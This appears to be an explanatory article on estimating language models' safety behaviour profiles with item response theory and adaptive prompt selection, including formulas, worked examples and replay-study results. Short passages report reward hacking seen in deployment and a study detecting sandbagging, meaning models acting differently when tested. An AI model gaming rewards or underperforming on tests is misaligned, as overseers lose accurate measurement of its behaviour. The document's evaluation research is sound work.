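# Estimating a language model's behaviour profile from a few adaptively chosen prompts

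## What a behaviour profile is and why it is estimated from few prompts

A behaviour profile describes how strongly a language model tends to do things such as refuse harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, take risks, and answer when it does not know. Evaluators estimate it by giving the model prompts and scoring the answers. Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 safety prompts and a new version of the model to test every week, but only enough money to run 50 prompts on each version. If the model would handle 90% of the 5,000 safely, an estimate from 50 random prompts will fall between about 82% and 98% in 95% of weeks, so a new version that handles only 86% safely will often score no worse than the last one. Adaptive testing tries to get a better estimate from the same number of prompts by choosing each one based on the answers so far.

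Real prompt sets are larger than this. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, estimate that running modern safety suites in full takes around 100,000 responses. The six benchmarks (published sets of test prompts) they analysed range from 100 to 11,435 prompts and total 19,902, so one model answering every prompt once produces about a fifth of that number. An estimate in money is available only for general-purpose testing. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cite a 2022 estimate of over $10,000 in fees, or 4,000 hours of GPU time, to run a single model through HELM, a broad suite from Stanford. Scoring costs extra when a commercial language model does it, and developers want results for many intermediate versions as well as the finished one.

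Much of this money yields little information. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets in HELM's safety suite that might plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. A prompt that every model passes costs as much to run as any other but does little to distinguish between models.

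### The terms

An item is a prompt plus a rule for scoring the answer. For example, "Write a phishing email" becomes an item only once someone has decided whether a refusal, a partial answer or a lecture on fraud counts as safe. The full set of items is called the item bank.

The judge is whatever applies the rule. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK government's AI Security Institute, used each benchmark's own judge. One judge searches the answer for fixed strings, and another is a language model fine-tuned for the job. Judges make mistakes, which affect the score. *Application*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measuring AI systems, gives an example. If a model answers 5% of prompts harmfully, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 4% of harmless ones, the reported rate is 8.3%. If a second,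 equally safe model writes long-winded refusals and the judge flags 10% of them, its reported rate is 14%.

A trait is an unobserved quantity that an evaluator infers from a language model's answers, such as strictness towards harmful requests. Papers write it as θ and often call it "ability", even when it means a readiness to refuse. Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind most adaptive tests, gives the probability of a safe answer based on the language model's trait and the item's properties, mainly how hard the item is and how sharply it separates language models.

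Most traits in a behaviour profile are propensities. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) define a propensity as what a system tends to do, as distinct from a capability, which is what it can do. A model may know enough biology to help with a weapon and still decline nearly every time. Benchmarks labelled as safety tests mix the two. For example, the biology part of WMDP, one of the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed, is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which a correct answer counts as unsafe.

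Propensities also differ from capabilities in that they can be too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15. A model with too little risk aversion goes for the $500 and one with too much takes the $10, so a model succeeds only if its risk aversion falls within a band.

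A profile is either a set of such positions or membership of one of a few behavioural types (latent classes), such as "refuses anything that mentions weapons". Several numbers can show differences that a single total misses. Suppose half the prompts in a bank are harmful requests and half are harmless ones that sound alarming. Model A handles 95% of the harmful half and 55% of the harmless half correctly, while Model B handles 75% of each correctly. Both score 75% overall, so the total doesn't show that A is better on harmful requests and B is better on harmless ones. Stewart and colleagues make the same criticism of published safety totals, which can rank models but cannot show that one model is safer than another on any particular attribute.

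Reliability is the degree to which a repeated or equivalent measurement gives the same result. If the evaluator reruns the same fifty prompts with one line of the instructions reworded, and refusals drop from 90% to 80%, the test is unreliable. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) cites earlier findings that minor changes to the instructions substantially shift a model's questionnaire profile.

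Validity is how far a score supports what people infer from it. A model that refuses every sensitive topic will get a perfect score on a bank of harmful requests every time. The score is reliable, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. Stanford AIMS Lab addresses this by adding harmless items to the bank. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) breaks validity into separate questions: whether the items cover the relevant domain, whether scores relate as expected to scores on similar and different attributes, and whether scores support claims about later behaviour. Stewart and colleagues adopt psychometrician Denny Borsboom's stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores.

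Few benchmarks provide evidence on any of this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks with 29 experts and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks define and score what they measure. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A short test built from a benchmark with these weaknesses will have them too.

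### What a short test is meant to estimate

The narrowest target is the bank score, the result the model would get on all 5,000 items. It is also the easiest to check, because the evaluator can occasionally run all 5,000 and compare. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population, because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. An evaluator who reports that a model "refuses 90% of harmful requests" without mentioning the bank is making a claim about the wider population.

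A more ambitious target is the model's position on a trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that trait estimates, unlike raw pass rates, stay on a common scale when different models answer different items. An adaptive test needs this property. However, the estimate depends on the calibration cohort, the group of models whose answers determined the items' properties.

Models with similar bank scores can also have quite different trait positions. On one benchmark of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but models at 0.957 and 0.999, a difference of about 42 answers, could lie nearly five units apart on the trait scale. The distance may reflect a real difference in safety, or it may arise because a logistic curve turns small score differences near its ceiling into large trait differences. The scores alone are not enough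 to tell which. Whole profiles are even harder to recover from a few answers. In *SkillEval* (2026), which covers skills rather than safety, 100 adaptively chosen answers gave an agreement of 0.53 with the profile from all 7,618, compared with 0.45 for random choice.

Behaviour in use is how often the model does the thing in question when real people talk to it. This is usually what the evaluator's employer wants to know, and a test can estimate the bank score accurately but still fail to estimate behaviour in use. Suppose the fifty prompts reproduce the 5,000-item score to within a point every week, and the bank consists of blunt, one-line requests. This week's version of the model refuses those requests as often as last week's did, but it gives way more readily after twenty turns of friendly conversation, and harmful answers in use double. The fifty prompts don't show this change, and running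 all 5,000 wouldn't show it either.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares pre-release tests with what the company's models later did in ChatGPT. One test used real user prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. Among categories of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, it predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as a coin flip. Another test, in which the new model continued a representative sample of recent conversations, was right in 12 of 13. Thirteen cases are not many, and OpenAI was assessing its own method. Still, the prompts in the first test also came from real traffic, so it did poorly because of which prompts it contained, not because they were artificially phrased.

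Williams and colleagues report a kind of reward hacking (gaining credit without doing the task as intended) at 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation. At that rate, fifty ordinary turns would contain an example less than 2% of the time. A fifty-prompt test for such rare behaviour therefore has to provoke it, so the test's failure rate doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own short tests. Their results show that fewer items can reproduce a benchmark, but don't establish whether the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

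### Three kinds of short test

A fixed short test gives every model the same small set of items, say fifty. Maia Polo and colleagues built several such tests. One of their methods groups items that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, picks one representative from each group, and weights it by the group's size. The results are easy to compare, and anyone can run the test without special software. But some of the items will be far too easy or too hard for any given model, and a developer who knows the items can train on them.

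An adaptive test gives different models different items from a bank. The evaluator first calibrates the bank on the answers of many models. A program then gives the new model an item of medium difficulty, such as a request for a phishing email framed as staff training. If the model answers safely, the program raises its estimate of the trait and picks a harder item, perhaps the same request buried in a long role-play. If the model answers unsafely, the program lowers the estimate and picks an easier item. This continues until the money runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

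Calibration can take as many answers as the short tests save. Running 100 models through 5,000 items takes 500,000 answers before the first short test begins, although such answers are already public for many popular benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that calibration is worthwhile for a bank that evaluators will reuse across many models, but that running the full benchmark may be better for a one-off evaluation. They prefer fixed subsets when comparability and simplicity matter most, and adaptive selection when the priority is to match the full ranking with few items.

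The remaining option is to write new prompts during the test, each in response to what the model has just done. People can write them, as in DynaBench, where human authors wrote items to fool current models, and language models can write them at much greater scale. Such a test can find failures that nobody writing a prompt bank thought of. But there is no record of how other models answered a new prompt, so its difficulty has to be predicted or rated with a rubric. The judge also has to grade material that nobody has checked it on. If two models get entirely different prompts, their failure rates may differ because of the prompts rather than the models.

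### From human examinees to language models

Adaptive testing was first developed for people. Current papers trace it to Frederic Lord's 1980 book on the practical uses of item response theory and a 1984 article by David Weiss and Gage Kingsbury on computerised adaptive testing in education. Large standardised examinations such as the SAT and the GRE use the same statistical methods. Human testing usually has thousands of examinees, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models for 5,255 items, in what they describe as the largest analysis of its kind for safety. Many of those models are successive versions from the same developer, so they supply less independent information than 192 unrelated models would.

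Language researchers were using item response theory by 2016, at first to describe datasets and rank systems. Adaptive selection followed in 2023. In 2024, *tinyBenchmarks* did much to show that small tests could work, although it used a fixed set of items. With 100 items from the 14,000-question knowledge test MMLU, it estimated a model's accuracy on the full test with an average error under two percentage points. Fluid Benchmarking, a 2025 method, combined item response theory with adaptive selection. All of this work measured capability, where higher scores are better and questions usually have a right answer.

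The extension to safety and propensities dates from 2026. Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covered eight, including tests of over-refusal and truthfulness. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues changed the underlying model to allow for bands and tried it on four propensities, including risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. The battery from Romero and colleagues, released in October, covers 28 propensities with 8,376 items written by a language model. A second language model rated each item on a seven-level scale without seeing its intended range. It matched both ends of the range exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The items' ranges are therefore roughly what their makers intended, but the check did not involve measuring any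 actual system.

### What different studies can show

Replay studies take answers that models have already given to a whole prompt bank, hide most of them, and count how few a short test needs. They require no new model runs, and the researcher knows the result the test should reach. But that result is a bank score or a trait fitted to the same bank. A recorded answer also stays the same each time the simulation draws it, so a replay of single answers cannot reveal that a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes complies. Researchers can use correlations between models to study a separate question, how many traits a profile needs, but the answer can change with the models in the sample.

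Researchers can give a model a known tendency, for example by instructing it to be extremely cautious, and then check whether a test detects it. However, caution produced by instruction may be easier to detect than caution acquired in training. Live tests that write their own prompts can find behaviour that a fixed bank of prompts does not cover, but there is no full-bank score to check their results against. Rewording and repeating prompts tests reliability directly. Claims about behaviour in use can only be checked against records of real conversations, and developers hold most of those records.

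## The theory of choosing the next prompt

An adaptive test chooses each prompt by calculating how much the answer to each remaining prompt should narrow the estimate of the model's trait. The calculation depends on a formula that links traits to answers.

### The two-parameter logistic model

The usual formula is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives a language model with trait θ a probability of answering an item safely of

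P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difficulty b lies on the same scale as θ. When θ equals b, the language model answers safely half the time. The discrimination a sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. If a is 2, moving θ from half a unit below b to half a unit above it raises P from 27% to 73%. If a is 0.8, the same move raises P only from 40% to 60%.

The Rasch model is a simpler version of the 2PL that gives every item the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this restriction on their eight safety benchmarks and rejected it for all eight, because the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. In their tests, adding parameters for lucky guesses and slips rarely improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The 2PL assumes that a higher θ always makes the scored answer more likely, so a tendency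 that a model can have too much of needs a different formula.

Once the evaluator knows a and b for each item, the remaining unknown is θ. The program starts from a standard normal prior, which means that before any answers arrive it expects θ to be around 0, the average, with a standard deviation of 1. It then combines the prior with the answers and takes the most probable value of θ. Under the 2PL, that value satisfies

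θ = Σ a(x − P),

where the sum runs over the items asked so far and x is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Each term is the surprise in an answer multiplied by the item's discrimination. If the program expected a safe answer with 95% probability, getting one adds only 0.05a to the sum, while an unsafe answer subtracts 0.95a.

Without the prior, a language model that had answered every item safely so far would get an infinite estimate. That happens at the start of most tests, and on easy safety banks it can last for the whole test. The prior keeps the estimate finite but also pulls the estimates for unusual models towards the average. After only a few prompts, an exceptionally unsafe model will therefore tend to look safer than it is.

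### Information and the standard error

Fisher information measures how much an answer should sharpen the estimate of θ. For one item under the 2PL it is

I = a²P(1 − P).

The information a prompt gives is the squared slope of its probability curve divided by the variance of the answer. The slope is aP(1 − P), where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the probability of a safe answer. The variance is P(1 − P), so the information is a²P(1 − P). It is highest when P is one half, and doubling the discrimination at that point quadruples it. If two prompts discriminate equally well, one that a model answers safely 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it answers safely half the time.

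If the answers are independent given θ, the information from several items adds up. The standard error of the estimate is then approximately

SE = 1/√(1 + ΣI),

where the 1 comes from the prior. Spagliardi and colleagues leave out the 1, which is a common approximation, and get a larger standard error early in the test. By the time the items have supplied 10 units of information, the two versions differ by only about 5%.

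A stopping rule defines when the estimate is good enough. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* lists several, including a standard error of at most 0.3, a reliability of at least 0.95 (here, the share of the prior variance that the test has removed) and a fixed number of items. To reach a standard error of 0.3, the items must supply about 10.1 units of information. An item with a = 1 supplies at most 0.25 units, so the test needs at least 41 such items, or at least 11 if a = 2. These minimums assume that every item matches the model's trait exactly.

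The bank and the budget therefore determine whether a stopping rule can take effect. The textbook's simulation sets a reliability target of 0.95 but gives each simulated respondent at most 30 items with a = 1. Even perfectly matched items would give a reliability of only 0.88. The adaptive and random tests therefore both run to 30 items, and the simulation can't show that the adaptive test needs fewer items.

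### The adaptive loop

With these formulas, the test runs as follows:

1. Set the estimate of θ to 0.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current estimate, and ask the item with the most.
3. Have the judge score the answer as safe or unsafe.
4. Re-estimate θ from all the answers so far, and calculate the standard error.
5. Stop if the standard error is below the target or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

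Suppose the bank has three items. Item A is a blunt request for a phishing email. Item B asks for the same email and presents it as staff training. Item C buries the request in a long role-play.

| Item | a | b | P at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.96 | already asked |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

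At θ = 0 the program sends B, which is about seven times as informative as A and five times as informative as C. The language model declines to write the email, the judge scores the answer as safe, and the estimate rises to about 0.61. A is now slightly less informative, because the model's refusal is more predictable. C is more informative, because a safe answer to it now seems less unlikely. The program sends C, the model writes the email, and the estimate falls to about 0.47.

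At that estimate, B and C provide 0.93 and 0.33 units of information. Adding 1 for the prior gives 2.26, so the standard error is 1/√2.26, or about 0.67. A 95% range runs from roughly −0.8 to 1.8, so the estimate is still very uncertain after two answers. A rule that stops when the standard error reaches 0.3 would need many more items, and this bank has only one left.

The evaluator can also turn θ back into an estimated bank score by averaging P over the items. At θ = 0.47 the probabilities for A, B and C are 0.76, 0.63 and 0.18, which gives a score of 52%.

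How many prompts the loop saves depends on the bank. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues simulated 200 respondents on banks built from 25 datasets. Adaptive choice cut the number of items by up to 82% compared with random choice. On the safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024, an adaptive test with a large bank reached a reliability of 95% after 50 questions, while one with a small bank did not. The simulated respondents answer exactly as the formula assumes, which real language models may not do, so these results show what the method can save when its assumptions hold.

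The most informative items also change as a model changes. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates this with a simulated model whose ability rises steadily during training. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the most informative items at the end of training are very different from those at the start. Similarly, an evaluator who tests a new version every week with the same fifty prompts could learn little from them once the model passes nearly all of them, even if they suited the early versions.

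### Several traits at once

A behaviour profile usually has more than one trait, so θ becomes a list of numbers, or vector. For two traits, the formula becomes

P = σ(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ − d).

The item's loadings, α₁ and α₂, measure how strongly each trait affects the answer, and d sets the item's overall difficulty. For example, θ₁ could be the tendency to refuse harmful requests and θ₂ the tendency to answer harmless ones that sound alarming. A blunt request for a phishing email might load only on θ₁, and "How do I kill a Python process?" only on θ₂. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could load on both.

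With several traits, an item's information is the matrix P(1 − P)ααᵀ, where α is the vector of the item's loadings. The diagonal entries measure information about each trait separately, and the off-diagonal entries measure information that the traits share. The program adds the matrices of the items asked so far to a matrix for the prior. The inverse of the sum approximates the covariance matrix of the trait estimates.

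Choosing the item with the most information does not always reduce the total variance the most. Suppose the test has already used many harmful requests, and the information matrix is diagonal, with entries of 6 for θ₁ and 1.5 for θ₂. The variances are 1/6 and 1/1.5, which sum to 0.83. Another harmful request, with a loading of 2 and P = 0.5, would add 1 unit of information about θ₁ and reduce the sum to 0.81. A harmless request with a loading of 1.2 and the same P would add only 0.36 units about θ₂ but reduce the sum to 0.70, so it is the better choice.

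A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances. D-optimality minimises the determinant of the inverse matrix, which corresponds to the volume of the region of plausible trait values. In this example, the harmless request is the best choice under both criteria. E-optimality minimises the variance in the most poorly measured direction, so that no part of the profile is left almost unknown.

Sometimes an item depends partly on a trait that the evaluator doesn't want to measure. For example, refusing a request hidden in a long cipher depends partly on the ability to read the cipher. Lee and Li (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, analyse a rule that minimises the variance of the estimates of the wanted traits plus a small weight times the variance for the unwanted ones. The weight can't be zero in their analysis, because a test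 that ignores the unwanted trait may no longer separate it from the wanted one. In simulations with two traits and 30 items, every information-based rule beat random choice. Reducing the weight improved accuracy on the wanted trait and modestly reduced it on the other.

Their paper also addresses a problem with the standard error. The textbook formula was derived for data collected without regard to earlier results, but in an adaptive test the choice of items depends on earlier answers. Lee and Li prove that the formula still works for long tests if, among other conditions, information about every trait keeps accumulating and the average information settles down. A test that used only harmful requests after some point would break the first of these conditions. The proof covers estimates made without a prior, and it doesn't establish how long a test must be. Their simulations suggest that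 item selection starts to settle at around 30 items, although Lee and Li gave the simulated program the correct item properties.

Adaptive selection can also use a very narrow set of items. In one of Lee and Li's simulated tests, the program used only 5 of the 30 item types. If the types were different ways of asking for harmful things, such as role-play or foreign-language prompts, the test could estimate its traits precisely and still miss most of those ways. Operational tests therefore constrain the selection. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, by Han and Huh, describes content balancing, which guarantees coverage of each topic, and exposure control, which limits how often an item appears. Both reduce statistical efficiency somewhat. Exposure control matters for language models too, since a developer may train on prompts that a test uses heavily.

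When the aim is to predict scores, items can be chosen to make those predictions less uncertain. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, do this with V-optimality, which minimises the uncertainty of the predictions for a chosen set of target items. They collected answers from 65 language models to 109,564 items measuring capabilities rather than safety. After 16 items, their method predicted scores on 112 tasks from which it had drawn no items, with an average error below seven percentage points. Using 128 items only reduced the error to below six. They also divided each item's information by its expected cost in tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a seven-point error from 141,000 to 22,000.

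Sixteen answers can be enough because the traits correlate across models. Krumdick and colleagues built those correlations into the prior, so an answer about one ability also shifts the estimates of others. Relying on correlations is risky in a safety profile. If models that refuse harmful requests usually refuse harmless ones as well, the program will predict that a new model does both until there is evidence to the contrary. If a developer had just fixed over-refusal, a test made up mostly of harmful requests would produce a profile that wrongly showed the model still refusing harmless ones.

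### Latent classes and expected information gain

A latent class model replaces the continuous scale with a few types of respondent, each with its own probability of refusing each prompt. The evaluator estimates the types and their probabilities from a calibration cohort, then uses the test to infer which type a new model probably belongs to. After each answer, the program multiplies the current probability of each type by the probability that a model of that type would give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

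The program can use expected information gain here instead of Fisher information, which doesn't apply because a class has no slope. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to Dennis Lindley in 1956. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1.58 bits for three equally likely classes and 0 when the class is certain. The expected gain of a prompt is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes the strategy of choosing the option with the highest expected gain at every step.

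Suppose the three classes are strict, moderate and permissive, and the program assigns them equal probability. Prompt X is a borderline question about household chemicals. Strict models refuse it with probability 0.9, moderate ones with 0.5 and permissive ones with 0.1. Prompt Y is a plainly harmful request. Strict and moderate models both refuse it with probability 0.9, and permissive ones with 0.1.

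A quicker way to calculate the expected gain is to take the entropy of the answer and subtract the entropy that would remain if the class were known. For X, the overall chance of refusal is 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the class would still leave 0.65 bits on average, because a moderate model refuses X half the time. The gain is therefore 0.35 bits. For Y, the overall chance of refusal is 0.63 and the entropy is 0.95 bits, but knowing the class would leave only 0.47 bits on average. The gain is 0.48 bits, so the program chooses Y.

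A rule that picked the prompt with the least predictable answer would have chosen X. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty that more questions can reduce from variation that would remain however many questions one asked. Much of the uncertainty about X would remain.

If the model refuses Y, the probabilities become 47% strict, 47% moderate and 5% permissive. Another prompt with the same refusal rates as Y would now yield only 0.12 bits, since it can't separate strict models from moderate ones. X would yield 0.20 bits, so the program sends X next.

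Expected information gain also works for continuous traits. *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) shows that with several traits, this rule favours items whose probability of a positive answer varies most across the plausible trait values. It uses all of those values, while the Fisher rule in the loop above uses only the current best estimate. The difference matters most in the first few questions, when the best estimate is little more than a guess. Expected information gain requires more computation than the Fisher rule.

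Classes suit a test better than continuous traits when models fall into a few types, or when the evaluator has to choose between types. For example, one group of models might refuse anything that mentions weapons but answer every medical question, while another does the reverse. No single scale of strictness describes both groups. Classes also suit a test meant to identify which of three known models is running behind a provider's interface.

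Continuous traits are better when models differ by degrees, as successive versions of one model often do. Dividing such models into classes separates nearly identical versions and hides gradual drift within a class. Classes also need plenty of calibration data. If 60 models split evenly into six classes, each class's refusal probability on a prompt is estimated from ten answers and can have a standard error of 0.16. The class probabilities always add up to 1, so a model unlike any in the cohort can still get a 95% probability of being "moderate" if that class fits badly but better than the others.

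### When the assumptions fail

The loop relies on known item properties, answers that are independent given θ, the right number of traits and a stable respondent. Latent class tests rely on much the same assumptions, but need the right number of classes instead of traits. When one of these assumptions fails, the test usually still finishes with a small standard error.

The properties of items are also estimates. Suppose B's true discrimination is 1 instead of 2. At θ = 0, its true information is 0.25, but the program calculates 0.96. After a safe answer, the program moves its estimate of θ to 0.61, when it should move it to 0.44. Adaptive selection makes such errors worse because it favours items with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high by luck. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one benchmark without regularisation on half of their models, the 25 most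 discriminating items kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. Properties can also go out of date. If developers train on a prompt, it becomes easier for their new models, and the program will treat the safe answers as evidence of general caution.

Independence given θ means that once the trait is known, one answer doesn't help predict another. Five rewordings of the same phishing request break this assumption. A model with a specific weakness on phishing will probably fail all five, and the program will count that one weakness as five separate pieces of evidence. If the answers are always identical, the five items provide only a fifth of the information the program counts. A shared prompt template can also make answers depend on each other. So can asking the questions in one conversation, because a model that has just refused twice may be more likely to refuse again. Starting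 a new conversation for each item prevents this carryover. The method of Wang and colleagues assumes that the order of earlier questions doesn't affect the next answer, which is more plausible with separate conversations.

Using too few traits hides differences between behaviours, as a single total score does, and an adaptive test can make those differences even harder to notice. If most highly discriminating items measure refusal of harmful requests, the program will keep choosing them and hardly test other behaviours. Two models may also get different mixtures of items, so that their single scores don't measure quite the same thing. Using too many traits leaves too few answers for each. Fifty answers spread over ten traits give about five per trait, so much of the resulting profile will reflect the prior.

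A stable respondent has the same θ throughout the test. If a provider replaces the model halfway through, the estimate will describe neither version. Answers can also vary randomly. A P of 0.7 can mean that 70% of models with the same θ answer the item safely, or that this particular model does so on 70% of attempts. If most of the variation is between attempts, a single answer may misrepresent how the model usually handles that prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends collecting several answers per item or using a method that accounts for the variation.

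A scoring error early in the test also affects which items come next. In the worked example, suppose the model refuses B but the judge mistakes the refusal for compliance. The estimate drops to −0.44 instead of rising to 0.61. At −0.44, A has 0.15 units of information and C has 0.11, so the program asks A, the easy item. A safe answer to A is not very surprising, so it raises the estimate only to −0.27. A safe answer to C would have raised it to 0.25, but the program has postponed C as too hard.

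If the test eventually included all three items, their order would make no difference, because the estimate depends only on the items and the answers, so the harm comes from stopping early. In a longer test with good items, later answers gradually correct the mistake. In a ten-item test there may be too few of them to do so, and the standard error won't reveal the problem, because it depends on the items and the estimate, not on whether the judge was right. An evaluator can reduce the risk by starting with a few fixed items of varied difficulty, choosing items by expected information gain, or checking the judge's first few decisions by hand.

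Person-fit statistics offer a partial check on these methods. They compare a model's answers with those expected at its estimated θ, so a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones stands out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to look for sandbagging, which here means behaving differently because of the test. They instructed models to be extremely cautious either on selected items or on all of them. At a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic detected at least 80% of the selective cases. Caution on every item can go undetected because the answers look like those of a consistently safer model. Detecting it requires comparing θ with an earlier estimate.

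That check used 196 items covering a range of difficulties. A short adaptive test is poorly suited to it because the program picks items that the model has about an even chance of passing, so neither a pass nor a failure is surprising. To make person-fit useful, the evaluator has to include some very easy and very hard items.

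## Tests replayed on recorded answers: how many prompts are enough

A replay study starts with a table of recorded answers that has a row for each model and a column for each item. The researcher randomly assigns some models to a calibration cohort and uses their answers to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item. A program then simulates a short test for each remaining model, looking up its answers in the table. The researcher compares the resulting estimate with the model's score on the whole bank, repeats the process with new random splits and averages the results.

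A replay result means little without a random subset of the same size for comparison. Ten adaptive items may rank models in nearly the same order as 5,000 items because the selection rule chose informative items, or because the bank is so repetitive that any ten items would do the same.

Some studies measure the error in the estimated score, and others measure rank correlation, which is 1 when the short test and the full bank put the models in the same order and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For ten models without ties, it equals 1 − Σd²/165, where d is the number of places between a model's rank on the short test and its rank on the full bank. A correlation of 0.91 means that a typical model is about 1.2 places out, and 0.73 means about 2.1 places. The two measures can disagree, because a test that scores every model five points too high still has a perfect rank correlation,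 and a test that is accurate to within a point can put models with nearly equal scores in the wrong order.

### Capability benchmarks

An adaptive test differs from a random sample in how it chooses items and in reporting θ instead of a pass rate. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* measures the effects of these two differences separately. It calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models from a public leaderboard, then replayed tests on versions of six other models saved during training. To check validity, it used the short test on one benchmark to predict the model's rank on a different benchmark of the same capability.

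With 10 items per benchmark, ranks estimated from the pass rate on random items were off from the true rank by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items by θ reduced this error to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it further to 10.1. With 500 items, the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. θ scoring reduced the error more than adaptive selection did, and selection made almost no difference with 500 items.

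Selection had a more lasting effect on how steady scores were from one training version to the next. The study added up the rises and falls between successive versions and divided the total by the overall change. Even with 500 items, this ratio was 4.9 for adaptive tests and over 10 for both kinds of random test. Someone tracking a single model from week to week would see far fewer false alarms with the adaptive test, provided the model improves as steadily as models in training usually do.

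Adaptive tests also picked fewer mislabelled questions. A random 100-item sample of the knowledge test MMLU contained 0.75 of them on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive sample. A question with the wrong answer key tends to discriminate poorly, because knowing the subject doesn't help a model to pass it. For the same reason, adaptive tests should rarely pick safety items that a judge scores erratically, although the study didn't test this.

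Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated their method, ATLAS, on a much larger cohort of between 3,467 and 4,680 models for each of five benchmarks. Before calibrating, they removed items whose correlation with a model's total score was below 0.1. This filter removes items with negative discrimination, which strong models fail more often than weak ones. Such items are usually faulty on a knowledge test, but in a safety bank made up mostly of harmful requests, a harmless request could also have negative discrimination, because the cautious models with the highest totals would be the most likely to refuse it. Applying the filter to a mixed bank could therefore delete the over-refusal items needed for the profile.

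ATLAS stops once it has used at least 30 items and the standard error is below a set limit. On HellaSwag, with a limit of 0.1, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items, and its estimate differed from the full-bank θ by 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. The error fell to 0.087 when Li and colleagues calculated the full-bank θ with the short test's formula.

Accuracy on the full benchmark is a plainer target, and on this measure the adaptive tests did less well.

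| Benchmark | Adaptive items | Adaptive error (points) | Error of 100 random items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| ARC | 89 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The comparison slightly favours random sampling because the adaptive tests are shorter. The error of a random sample is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size. By that rule, a random sample of 48 TruthfulQA items would have an error of about 3.0 points, which is larger than the adaptive test's. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, a random sample of 70 items would have an error of about 3.1 points, which is smaller than the adaptive test's.

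With a looser limit, the GSM8K test stopped after 31 items with an error of 4.2 points. The stricter limit more than doubled the test's length but reduced the error by only 0.3 points, whereas pure sampling error would have fallen by a third. The remaining error probably comes from the formula that converts θ into an accuracy. Full-bank accuracy counts every item equally, including weakly discriminating items that have little effect on the estimate of θ. If θ predicts those items poorly, estimating it more precisely doesn't reduce the error much.

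### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues took recorded answers for four safety benchmarks from HELM Safety, Stanford's public safety leaderboard. For the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP, they ran 29 models themselves for about $100. They held out ten models at a time, calibrated on the rest, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits.

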